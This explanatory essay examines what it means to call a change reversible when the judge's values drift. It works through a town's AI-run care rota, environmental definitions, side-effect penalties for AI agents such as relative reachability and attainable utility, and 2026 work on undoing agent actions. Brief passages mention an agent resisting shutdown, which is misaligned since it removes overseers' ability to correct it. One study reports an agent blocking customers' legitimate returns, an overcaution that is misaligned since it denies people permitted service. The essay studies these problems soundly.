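# Reversibility when the judge of reversal has changed

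## What a claim of reversibility says

In the everyday sense, a change is reversible if people can go back to how things were before it. Doctors say this about treatments and lawmakers about new rules, usually to reassure people that the step can be undone if it turns out badly. The reassurance depends on someone later judging the result to be bad and wanting the earlier state back. But some changes also alter the person who judges them. People who live for years with a new technology, treatment or law may come to value different things. They may then see no reason to go back, or disagree with their earlier selves about what going back would mean.

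Suppose a town council lets an AI system assign all home-care visits for ten years. Before that, human coordinators drew up the rota and tried to send each resident the same carer every week, even if the carer sometimes came late. The system sends whoever can arrive on time. The council promises residents that it can bring the human-run rota back. To be able to do so, it keeps the old records and pays a few people to stay trained in the work. After ten years, it asks residents what they want. People who once valued a familiar visitor now value punctuality, and most of them don't want the old rota back.

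The council can still do exactly what it promised, but residents accepted the promise because it protected something they cared about then and no longer do. By their original values, the town has lost something good and should return to the old rota, but by their current values, returning would make the service worse. It is unclear which judgment should count, or whether the option to return still protects anyone if nobody wants to use it.

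The *judge* is the person, group or AI system whose values one uses to assess a return, here the residents. The *original judge* is the judge with the values it held before the change, and the *changed judge* is the same judge with the values it held afterward. *Value drift* is change over time in what a judge values, whether or not it is for the worse.

### The parts of the claim

No one can check whether the town can reverse the change unless the claim specifies the baseline, how closely the town must match it, how the town would return to it, by when, and who judges whether it has. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions from the natural sciences, which differ in how they specify these details.

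The baseline is the state one compares the present with. Kim and colleagues (2022) use the climate's initial state. Schwinger and colleagues (2022) study an "overshoot", in which the world emits too much carbon dioxide and later removes some of it from the air. They compare the result with a simulated world that ends up with the same total emissions but never overshoots. By their definition, the overshoot can count as reversed even if the planet stays warmer than it was at the start, because the comparison world has warmed too. The town could likewise use the rota of ten years ago as its baseline, or the rota that the coordinators would be running today if the council had never bought the system, which might have fewer carers and more late visits.

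No restored state matches its baseline in every detail, so a claim of reversibility also needs a standard for which differences to ignore. Schwinger and colleagues ignore differences that fall within the comparison climate's natural variability. The town has no such standard ready to use. If new coordinators revive the old method with carers nobody knows yet, residents may disagree about whether the old service is back.

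Definitions also differ over which means of recovery count. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' body for assessing climate science, counts only recovery through natural processes. Yaron and colleagues (2010), writing about changes below the soil surface, call a change irreversible only if clean-up efforts also fail to reverse it. If a polluted field would never recover naturally but a contractor could clean it, the pollution is irreversible under the IPCC's definition but not under theirs.

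The IPCC has changed the time scale against which it judges recovery. The glossary of its fifth assessment report compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to reach the disturbed state. The glossary of the sixth compares recovery time with whatever time scale is of interest. Suppose the council would need three years to rebuild the rota. Three years is short compared with the ten years of the AI system, so the change counts as reversible on that scale. It doesn't count as reversible for a resident of ninety who can expect two more years at home.

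That comparison depends on whose time is being counted. *Irreversible Social Change*, by Pols and Romijn, defines irreversibility relative to a party. The effects of the change must be likely to last for the party's lifetime or longer, and the party must be unable to get the capacities and resources to undo them. The effects must also include the loss of something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or the creation of something it has reason to think has no equivalent. A new law can thus be irreversible for an individual but not for the government, and a 99-year lease on land in Tanzania can be irreversible for the smallholders who farmed the land but not for the country.

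The "party" in the definition both holds the means of return and judges whether anything irreplaceable has been lost. In the town these roles are split: the council has the staff and the records, while the residents know what a familiar carer was worth to them. The definition also doesn't specify when the judgment is made. At the start, a resident had reason to consider her carer irreplaceable. If a person's reasons follow her current values, she may have no such reason ten years later, and the change would then no longer be irreversible for her, even though the rota is the same. If her reasons depend on something firmer than her current values, the change may still be irreversible for her. Anyone who claims that a change is reversible therefore has to specify who is judging and when.

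Papers on environmental change often discuss reversibility without defining it. In 2023, Buhr and colleagues searched three databases for research on environmental change caused by people and found 14,705 records after removing duplicates. They sorted titles and abstracts with the help of machine-learning software, checked 996 articles in full and kept 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which reversibility or irreversibility played a key role. Of these, 74.7% gave no explicit definition, though more than half used the notion as a main criterion of the research. While 54.9% put the change on a scale of decades, centuries or millennia, 18.7% left the time scale unclear or omitted it, and 27.5% contained a warning or a note of urgency. The review covers only natural science published in English and excludes books and work that treats society and ecosystems as one system, so its percentages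 do not carry over to medicine or law. Usage is probably looser in work where reversibility is less central.

### Temporary changes and controllable ones

The council promised more than an eventual end to the AI-run rota. *No going back?* (Pugh, 2019), a paper on treating illness with electrodes in the brain, distinguishes two senses of "reversible". Pugh calls a change permanent if there is no going back to the earlier state, and reversible *simpliciter* (without qualification) if it is not permanent. "Full-blooded" reversibility also requires that someone have some control over whether and when each state holds.

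The common cold is reversible only in the weaker sense. In *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, Pugh imagines a friend who brings water and paracetamol to someone in bed with a cold and reassures them that the cold's effects are entirely reversible. The patient might reasonably ask for someone to reverse them now, but nobody can, because the effects end only once the immune system has cleared the infection.

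If the town's contract ran out after ten years and the coordinators then took over again, the AI-run rota would be temporary, but it would end without anyone deciding to end it. The council offered control, which somebody has to exercise. Suppose that residents vote on whether to bring the coordinators back, and that ten years of punctual visits have shaped their votes. The rota remains fully reversible for as long as the records and the trained staff last, but it becomes less likely that anyone will choose to reverse it.

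Facts about the past never reverse in either sense. Pugh points out that once a person has had a treatment, it will always be true that she had it, and the year she spent under it may have gone better or worse as a result. He sets this kind of permanence aside as trivial and asks about effects that someone could still change. Sunstein (2010) similarly remarks in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows. A resident who died in the sixth year will not get her old carer back. The past also limits what a return can be like for the living residents, who would remember a decade of visits that came on time when they went back to the old rota.

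In *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, a blog post on environmental policy, Ruhl (2007) treats irreversibility as a matter of degree because no system can run backwards in time. He asks how hard it would be to get back onto approximately the same path, and uses the term "high-resistance irreversibility" for cases where the effort may exceed what a society can spare. Pugh, by contrast, treats the permanence of any single effect as all or nothing, but allows that a whole procedure can be more or less reversible, depending on how many of its effects are reversible and how significant they are. A judge has to assess that significance.

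The question also arises for developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. In a companion text, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company expects an agent to fill in details that its instructions leave out while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". To do this, an agent probably needs some view of which effects a user could undo, since a user can usually put a moved file back but cannot make a recipient forget an email.

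### Description and evaluation

Calling a change "irreversible" can evaluate it as well as describe it. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and considers what each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The thermodynamic sense is the purely descriptive one. When physicists call the flow of heat from a hot cup into a cool room irreversible, they mean that the heat will not flow back on its own, and they are not judging whether that is bad. Buhr and colleagues, who draw on Manson, contrast this neutral usage with that of environmental research, where "irreversible" usually also marks a change as undesirable.

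The medical sense is harder to keep free of values. A doctor who calls damage irreversible describes what treatment can do, but also assumes that health is the state to return to, and few doctors would call a lasting cure "irreversible". What treatment can do also varies with circumstances, and *Death and irreversibility*, a paper on how to define human death, starts from the difficulty that the possibilities of reversal always depend on them. A stopped heart that a hospital team could restart may be impossible to restart on a remote hillside.

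In economics, claims of irreversibility depend on values through the idea of cost. Sunstein describes two ways to understand irreversibility. One refers to "option value", the value of precautions that keep choices open for an uncertain future, and the other to losses that are distinctive or even unique. Both depend on what people care about, and so does the simpler claim that a change is too costly to reverse. Bringing back the town's rota might cost the same in the tenth year as in the first. The change could still become too costly to reverse, because residents who missed their carers would have paid that sum and residents who prefer punctuality will not.

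A reversible change is not necessarily better than an irreversible one. Ruhl objects that people usually present irreversibility as bad, when the word is neutral in the study of complex systems. Pugh distinguishes the descriptive claim that a treatment's effects are reversible from the evaluative claim that this makes the treatment preferable, other things being equal. Minor surgery leaves a permanent scar and amputation permanently removes a limb, but nobody gives the two equal weight. Pugh adds that a permanent benefit is better than an equally large temporary one. If residents are right to prefer punctual visits, it is no great advantage that the council could easily end them.

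### The judge's three tasks

A judge assessing a return has three tasks, which disputes about reversibility often confuse. The first is to say what counts as the same, which determines whether the town has its old rota back or only something like it. The second is to rank returning against staying put, and the third is to decide whether to go back.

One resident may agree that new coordinators using the old method would restore the old service, think that service worse than the present one, and still vote to bring it back because her neighbour has dementia and needs to see a face he knows. Different people can also make these judgments. An inspector might certify the restored rota, residents might rank it, and the council might decide, perhaps against the ranking, because it has no money that year.

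Value drift can affect all three tasks. Someone who has come to care mainly about punctuality may overlook differences between carers that once mattered to her, and so accept a service as "the same" when she would earlier have rejected it. She may also reverse her ranking of the two rotas. If she has a say in the decision, she may use it to leave things as they are.

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III put all three tasks into one maxim, which Buhr and colleagues quote: people should not disturb an ecosystem in such a way that they cannot, "if we later wish, put it back as it was". "As it was" needs a standard of sameness, the wish expresses a ranking, and acting on the wish takes a decision. The changed judge is the people who later have that wish or lack it. Read literally, the maxim permits a change that removes the wish, so a town that could restore its rota but no longer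 wants to has complied in full. The residents who accepted the council's promise may also have wanted protection against losing the wish, which trained staff and old records could not provide.

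## Reachability: whether the earlier state can be reached again

Part of the council's promise is a matter of fact, because whether any course of action would bring back the old rota doesn't depend on what residents think of it. Computer scientists have defined this idea exactly, mainly to build AI systems that avoid irreversible damage.

The definition uses the terms of a *Markov decision process*, a standard model for making choices one step at a time. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, and an *action* is something the *agent*, the person or thing making the choices, can do in that state. Each action leads to a new state, often partly by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. In the town, "AI-run rota, with trained staff" and "human-run rota" are two states, advertising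 for coordinators is an action, and "advertise every year until enough people apply" is a policy.

### The formula and a small case

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy, and N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y. The discount factor γ (gamma) is greater than 0 and at most 1. When it is below 1, each extra step makes γ^N smaller. Because N may depend on chance, E denotes the average of γ^N over all possible outcomes, and "max" denotes the highest average that any policy achieves. The result is 1 if the world is already in state y, and 0 if no policy can lead there.

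Suppose that each step takes a year, that γ is 0.9, and that the council has two ways to get its coordinators back. It can recruit while the AI system keeps running, with an even chance each year of finding enough people. A failed year leaves the council where it was, so the value V of this policy is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × V), which gives V = 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. Or the council can cancel the AI contract at once and try to hire everybody within the year. This has an 80% chance of working, but if it fails, the trained staff leave for good and nobody can revive the old method, so its value is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The reachability of the old rota is the higher of the two values, about 0.82.

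The discount factor depends on who is judging, not on the town. If γ is 0.5, patient recruiting is worth only 0.33 and the gamble 0.40, so the gamble becomes the better way back. A ninety-year-old resident might well discount delay that steeply, but the council has little reason to.

If γ is 1, reachability is *undiscounted*, so a return after a century counts as much as a return next year. The formula then reduces to the highest probability that any policy ever reaches y. Patient recruiting scores 1, because the council will eventually succeed, and the gamble scores 0.8.

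### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues published their paper in 2018 and revised it in 2019. They wanted to stop AI agents from causing needless damage on the way to a goal. A robot that has to carry a box across a room should go around a vase in its path, even if its designer never thought to mention vases. Some earlier methods required the agent to keep the starting state within reach. As a fixed constraint, this would also forbid a robot to make an omelette, because nobody can put the eggs back together. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, which a valuable enough task can outweigh:

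total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The deviation d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation counts. This form became the common starting point for later work. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found that the same three-part form covers most proposals in the literature.

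The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to cross the room. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can get back to the starting state, and the agent receives a penalty for a change it didn't cause. Under two of the three deviation measures the researchers tested, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, which they call *interference*.

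The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so saving it counts as a deviation. Under several of the measures, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Undiscounted measures that counted only losses of reachability avoided this, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and carries no penalty.

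The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing the action later. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. To catch such effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulated the world forward with and without the latest action, keeping the agent idle afterward, and compared what happened.

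*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that the stepwise baseline has a fault even with this correction. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the broken vase is now the default and the agent has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start, which permits offsetting again.

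Lindner and colleagues argue that offsetting is desirable when the agent undoes something it did as a means to its goal, such as opening the door, and undesirable when it undoes the point of the task, such as rescuing the vase. They found no existing baseline that allows the first kind and prevents the second. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested avoiding this problem by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

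In the town, the stepwise baseline would have a larger effect. In the tenth year, doing nothing means letting the AI system carry on, so the baseline is the AI-run rota and bringing back the coordinators would be the deviation. Because the baseline moves with each step, it can't be used to measure how far all the steps together have taken the town from where it began.

### Measuring the distance from the baseline

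The most direct deviation measure is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of the baseline from the current state. Krakovna and colleagues call it *unreachability*. Its weakness is that any irreversible change brings it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, takes every state into account and averages the losses:

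d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

A room has three vases, which the agent can break but not mend. Each vase is either whole or broken, so the room has eight possible states. The agent can reach all eight from the baseline, where all three vases are whole. After it breaks one, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken, so the undiscounted measure is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it cannot reach seven of the eight states, so the measure is 7/8, or 0.875. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

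Krakovna and colleagues tested this difference with a box that blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent could later push it back, but would then be standing on the other side of the box, so neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state. With unreachability as the measure, both routes therefore scored the maximum, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the corner route scored higher because it made every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, and the agent took the longer route.

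The table shows in which tests the agent behaved as its designers intended, using discounted measures.

| Measure and test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, sushi | yes | yes | yes |
| Unreachability, vase | yes | no | yes |
| Unreachability, box | no | no | no |
| Relative reachability, sushi | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, vase | yes | no | yes |
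| Relative reachability, box | yes | yes | yes |

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state as baseline only because that state became unreachable whatever the agent did, so taking the dish did not reduce the agent's penalty. *Attainable utility*, a related measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, averages changes in how well the agent could pursue various goals. Like relative reachability, it passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline.

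These results come from tiny grid worlds. For each penalty and test, the experimenters chose the β that gave the best behaviour according to a hidden score for what the designer really wanted. The results show that a good setting exists, but a designer using the method elsewhere would often have to find it without such a score.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for remaining able to carry out any of a large set of possible future tasks, of which returning to the starting state is just one. An agent rewarded only for keeping the starting state within reach has no reason to prefer breaking an egg to setting the kitchen on fire, since both put that state out of reach. The wider reward would suit people who expect their wishes to change, because it protects options they don't yet know they will want.

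### Undoing what AI agents do

AI agents now edit shared files, change databases and place orders, and in 2026 several research groups worked on how to undo such actions. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes *weak* reversibility, where some path back to the earlier state exists after every possible outcome of an action, from *strong* reversibility, where a policy guarantees getting back. The paper also calculates the cost of getting back. In its example, a shopping agent can always undo adding an item to its cart at a cost of 1. If the agent has placed an order and the item has already shipped, the cheapest way back to a full cart costs 12: 10 for returning the item, 1 for a new search and 1 for adding the item again.

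But the item may sell out before the agent can add it, forcing the agent to search again. The agent will succeed eventually if every possible outcome eventually occurs, but there is no upper limit on how many searches that will take. Similarly, the patient council has an undiscounted reachability of 1, but nobody can name a year by which the coordinators will be back. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent might ask a human before it takes an action with no acceptable limit of this kind.

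Reachability also depends on the agent's means, as in the case of the stopped heart. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), Shaik and Venkataraman trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table without anyone resetting the scene after a mistake. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then put a shelf just below the edge, where the arm could reach it. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with an object out of reach. To label a state as recoverable or not, they saved the simulation in that state and tried recovery routines from it. A failed search is good evidence, but not proof, that there is no way back.

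*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five *Reversibility Classes* for actions on real software. The "principal" in their scheme is the actor whose authority and means of recovery are in question.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, as no outside state changes | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The principal can put the recorded earlier state back | Act, then notify |
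| R2 | Compensable | A further action leads to an accepted equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, R1, has three conditions. First, there must be a full record of the earlier state, because the changed state is usually not enough to recover it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, which leaves no trace of the 30 in the new setting. Second, the principal must already be able to write the old state back without another person's help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates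 this condition with a system that can return an agent's files and working context to a saved point, but cannot undo requests the agent has sent to outside services. The town's old rota fails at least the second and third conditions, since the council needs people to apply for the jobs and residents have already received ten years of visits.

R2 requires somebody to accept the result as equivalent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar class for agents whose users change their instructions halfway through a task. It counts an action as compensable if a follow-up leaves the world in a state acceptable under the *new* instructions. The same sent email may therefore be easy or impossible to compensate for, depending on what the user now wants.

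People may also disagree about which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 software tools and gave each a draft class. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, leaving two open for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher (less reversible) in 67 and lower in 6. The registry classed 31 of the 150 tools as restorable, while the review put only 2 in that class. Some of the gap came from different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might have observed the change. Sufi is a coauthor of the registry, and for 139 of the tools he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. The review is therefore weak evidence about how far people agree, and the 75 matches measure neither the registry's accuracy nor agreement between independent raters.

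*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades the reversibility of actions from 0 to 1 instead of using classes. A human curator records in advance how each tool's effects can be undone. An action with an exact inverse gets a score equal to the curator's confidence in that inverse, and so does an action whose inverse works only under some condition, while that condition holds. An action that people can only compensate for loses part of its score, and two kinds of irreversible action score 0. A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses any action below 0.80. If the curator's confidence is 0.95 and a cancellation fee takes off a tenth, the score is 0.855 and the action goes ahead. If the curator thinks the fee should take off a fifth, the score is 0.76 and the system refuses. The grade in Krakovna's formula reflects probability and delay, but the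 grade in *POLAR* also reflects how bad the curator considers the loss.

Kang and colleagues tried this on six AI models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In a separate airline test, a version of the system that recognised no inverses, and so refused nearly every change, did about as well as the full version. This suggests that much of the benefit came from refusing changes rather than from identifying which were reversible. In the shop, the system mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can have good reason to ask for.

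### Work done since the change

Successfully restoring an earlier state can destroy what people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file recovered the exact starting text but erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged. In a database test, an agent created a table and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted the row.

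Sah and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. In 300 tasks, an AI agent's setup went through one change that had to be undone and then a second, legitimate change. Restoring a full copy of the earlier setup erased the second change in all 300. Restoring only what the first change had affected kept the second change in all 300 tasks when the two changes were in different parts of the setup, but in only 159 when they were in the same part.

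Under the formula, restoring the full copy is a perfect success because it reaches the earlier state in a single step. But the starting state is the wrong target. The colleague wants the file as it would now be if the agent had never touched it, which is closer to the inaction baseline. Likewise, a literal return to the town's old rota would send carers to residents who have died and leave out everyone who has needed care since. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that lets users mark in advance which facts an agent must leave undisturbed. TaskVM restored a protected earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, while two ordinary agents, which had no restore command, did so in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5. There were few trials, and the method works only for things that users think to mark.

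### What the formula leaves open

Calculating reachability requires a list of states. In the room with three vases, a crude list might have only two states, "all vases whole" and "some vase broken". Relative reachability is then 0.5 whether one vase breaks or all three do. If the list is so fine that it includes the exact weather, almost every action changes the world permanently. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, and learning those weights from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues argue more generally that such measures need some notion of value, since an effect can be large and welcome. Which differences matter therefore depends partly on a judge.

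The baseline also has to come from outside. "Doing nothing" is a safe default for a cleaning robot but not for a moving car. On a winding road, doing nothing from any point onward leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues assumed that the baseline policy was given and left open how to choose one.

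The formula also assumes that the agent's only aim is to return to y, since it uses the best policy for getting there. The old rota's reachability would stay at 0.82 even if nobody in the town wanted the rota back.

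## Sameness: who says the restored state is the same

The reachability formula needs a target state, but no restored rota will match the old one in every detail. Whether the council has reached its target depends on a judge's *standard of sameness*, the rule for which differences to ignore.

### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, a short post on a forum for AI alignment researchers, Stuart Armstrong (2019) uses a thought experiment to show how much depends on this rule. A robot has to wade through a shallow pool to reach its destination. A bucket in front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

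When a robot kicks a bucket of water into a pool, whether anyone can reverse that same kick depends on what people care about in the water. If it is ordinary water and only the rough quantity matters, someone can refill the bucket from the pool. If a factory has carefully balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, someone can restore that exact balance, but only with a lot of difficult work. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, and she cares about the very molecules, nobody can get them back.

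Armstrong's argument has five steps:

1. Almost every action is irreversible if every detail counts.
2. People still treat many actions as reversible, because they can return to a state so similar that they don't care about the remaining difference.
3. What people care about can vary while the physical situation stays the same, as it does with the three buckets.
4. A measure that uses only the physical situation therefore cannot tell which kicks are reversible.
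5. A robot cannot escape the problem by treating every difference as important, because it could then do nothing at all.

He concludes that any workable measure of irreversibility has to include some information about human preferences.

Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that whether an act is irreversible depends on how it is described, and that every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description. This supports the first step.

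The fifth step answers the objection that the robot could walk round the bucket and lose only a few seconds. Armstrong replies that a robot that consistently followed this advice would have to avoid anything that could be a large and irreversible loss under some conceivable set of values. Walking round the bucket flattens some grass, and somebody could conceivably treasure that grass as it is. The robot must therefore be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and the kick is useful, and both of those conditions are value judgments.

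A more moderate robot could avoid only the losses that somebody is likely to mind. It could then walk on the grass and still spare the bucket. But it can't estimate how likely people are to mind without knowing something about them, and Armstrong says it needs that knowledge.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong's post mentions a measure that seems to need no such knowledge, the *attainable utility* measure from the grid-world tests above. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue extra goals besides its task:

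penalty = sum over all extra goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|

Q_i is how well the agent could expect to do at goal i if it took the action, or did nothing for one step, and then pursued only that goal. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of its Q-values for doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ (lambda), and subtracts that product from its task reward. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because designers would want to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, which increases its ability.

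The designer chooses the extra goals, but they need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their small simulated worlds as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. They say this works because abilities depend on one another. A crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few random goals often protects its ability to pursue the right one too.

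In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Turner replied that kicking the bucket would disturb most goals, so the robot would walk around it, and that this carried no real risk. Armstrong objected that the result depends on the robot's goals, and that kicking the bucket is sometimes the right thing to do.

A small calculation with invented numbers supports the objection. Suppose the robot has three extra goals: to have ten litres of water, to have water with this balance of salts, and to keep this very water. If it does nothing, it can score 10 on each. If it kicks over the bucket, it can still score 9 on the first, 4 on the second and 0 on the third. The penalty is the total drop in these scores, 1 + 6 + 10 = 17, or 0.57 of the total of 30. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot loses 0.38 reward, so it walks around the bucket if the shortcut is worth 0.3. Without the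 third goal, the penalty is 7 out of 20, and the robot kicks over the bucket because it loses only 0.23.

Under either set of goals, the robot treats the widow's bucket like an ordinary one. It spares every bucket if it has the third goal and kicks hers too if it doesn't. Random goals don't solve this because they can concern only differences that the robot's list of states or its sensors record. If the robot's camera can't distinguish bath water from pool water, the robot will treat them alike whatever its goals are.

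Another commenter, michaelcohen, pointed out that the measure can still get the factory's bucket roughly right without using anyone's preferences. For most goals that use the salt mixture, a fresh batch is as good as the old one, so the loss is roughly the cost of making another. An expensive mixture would then get more protection than a cheap one. By the same reasoning, the widow's bath water would get almost none, because it serves hardly any goal except hers.

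Turner's deeper reply was that literal reversibility matters little to his method, which aims to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get it to do what they want. For that purpose, the robot may not need to know whose water it is. But then the method doesn't measure whether the water is back. Turner and colleagues also want designers who gave an agent the wrong goal to be able to correct it before it makes the right goal unattainable. If the right goal included keeping the bath water, the correction comes too late, and the method falls short of its own aim.

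Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, summed up the dispute in the same discussion. A measure that uses no information about human values will give the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket as for kicking a worthless one. If the designer chooses goals that reflect what people want, the measure can distinguish the two buckets, but it then relies on preferences, as Armstrong said it must.

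Her own reply adjusts two settings. The first is β, the weight on the whole penalty in the earlier formula, which reflects how much the task matters. If the robot is running to put out a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can set β low, and the robot will kick any bucket in its way. Changing β scales the penalties for all buckets equally, so distinguishing between buckets requires the second setting, a separate weight for each state or goal. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested learning these weights from human feedback. In the discussion, she added that a system could infer them from the starting state, since people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

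Krakovna still relies on a judge but makes its task smaller, asking only that a measure need less information than a full account of human values. Armstrong replied that he fully agreed. He had never claimed that a robot needs to know everything people want, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small effect. If a system inferred the weights from people's surroundings in the town, though, the date of the council's records would determine whose standard it learned. A system studying them in the first year would find coordinators taking trouble to send the same carer each week, while one studying them in the tenth would find a service built around punctuality.

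Donald Hobson, also replying to Armstrong, tried to define reversibility using prediction instead of preferences. Some facts about the world stay useful for forecasting, such as the total energy of a solar system or the positions of its largest bodies. Others, such as a scrambled code computed from every object's position, are useless a second later. Hobson would give the robot an hour to act and another hour to undo what it did. He would call an action reversible if the robot could bring all the useful facts close to what they would have been if it had done nothing.

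This works well for one kind of bucket. If the water is for a nuclear reactor that will explode when the salts are slightly wrong, the robot can foresee that a tiny difference now will lead to an enormous one later, without asking what anyone values. But replacing the husband's bath water with pool water might change nothing that a forecaster would track, particularly if his widow never found out. Armstrong replied that human ideas of what is similar enough don't match physical ones. Someone who just needs a liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol, while the widow would accept no substitute.

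Hobson also offered simpler tests, such as whether the action and its reversal leave a difference "worth tracking", or whether they predictably affect a large amount of energy. Whether a difference is worth tracking depends on the purpose of the forecast. The energy test requires no judge. It would stop a robot from causing a hurricane, but it would let the robot burn someone's only letter from a dead parent. Hobson called his proposal a rough sketch and said he would not be surprised if nothing like it worked.

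### Standards as groups of states

The idea of similar enough can be made exact. A judge's standard of sameness sorts all possible states into groups, and the judge ignores any difference between two states in the same group. If a change takes the world from state s to state t, then:

the change is reversible for a judge if R(t; y) > 0 for at least one state y in that judge's group for s

Grading this as the reachability formula does means counting the steps until the world first enters the group. The group can be easy to reach even if each state in it is nearly impossible to reach. Someone who dips the bucket back into the pool will almost certainly draw about ten litres, but has almost no chance of drawing any particular set of molecules.

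One standard is *coarser* than another if each group under the finer standard lies wholly inside a group under the coarser one. For example, grouping by quantity alone is coarser than grouping by quantity and salts together. A judge with the coarser standard accepts every return that a judge with the finer standard accepts, and also some that the finer judge rejects, such as a bucket refilled with pool water. Reachability is therefore never lower under the coarser standard. A judge who puts each state in its own group finds almost every change irreversible, while a judge who puts all states in a single group finds every change reversible.

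Scientists can apply a coarse standard of sameness without saying so. Buhr and colleagues note that researchers may call the loss of glaciers reversible on geological timescales, since ice can return after many thousands of years. If species die out in the meantime, calling the whole change reversible implicitly treats those species as dispensable.

Two standards can also differ without either being coarser than the other. Suppose the town's original judge looks only at whether residents know their carers, and the changed judge looks only at how punctual the visits are. Under the old rota, the carers were familiar and sometimes late. The council now brings back the human coordinators, and the table shows whether each judge would call the result the same service as before.

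| Service under the returned coordinators | Original judge | Changed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar carers, sometimes late | same | same |
| New carers, sometimes late | different | same |
| Familiar carers, on time | same | different |
| New carers, on time | different | different |

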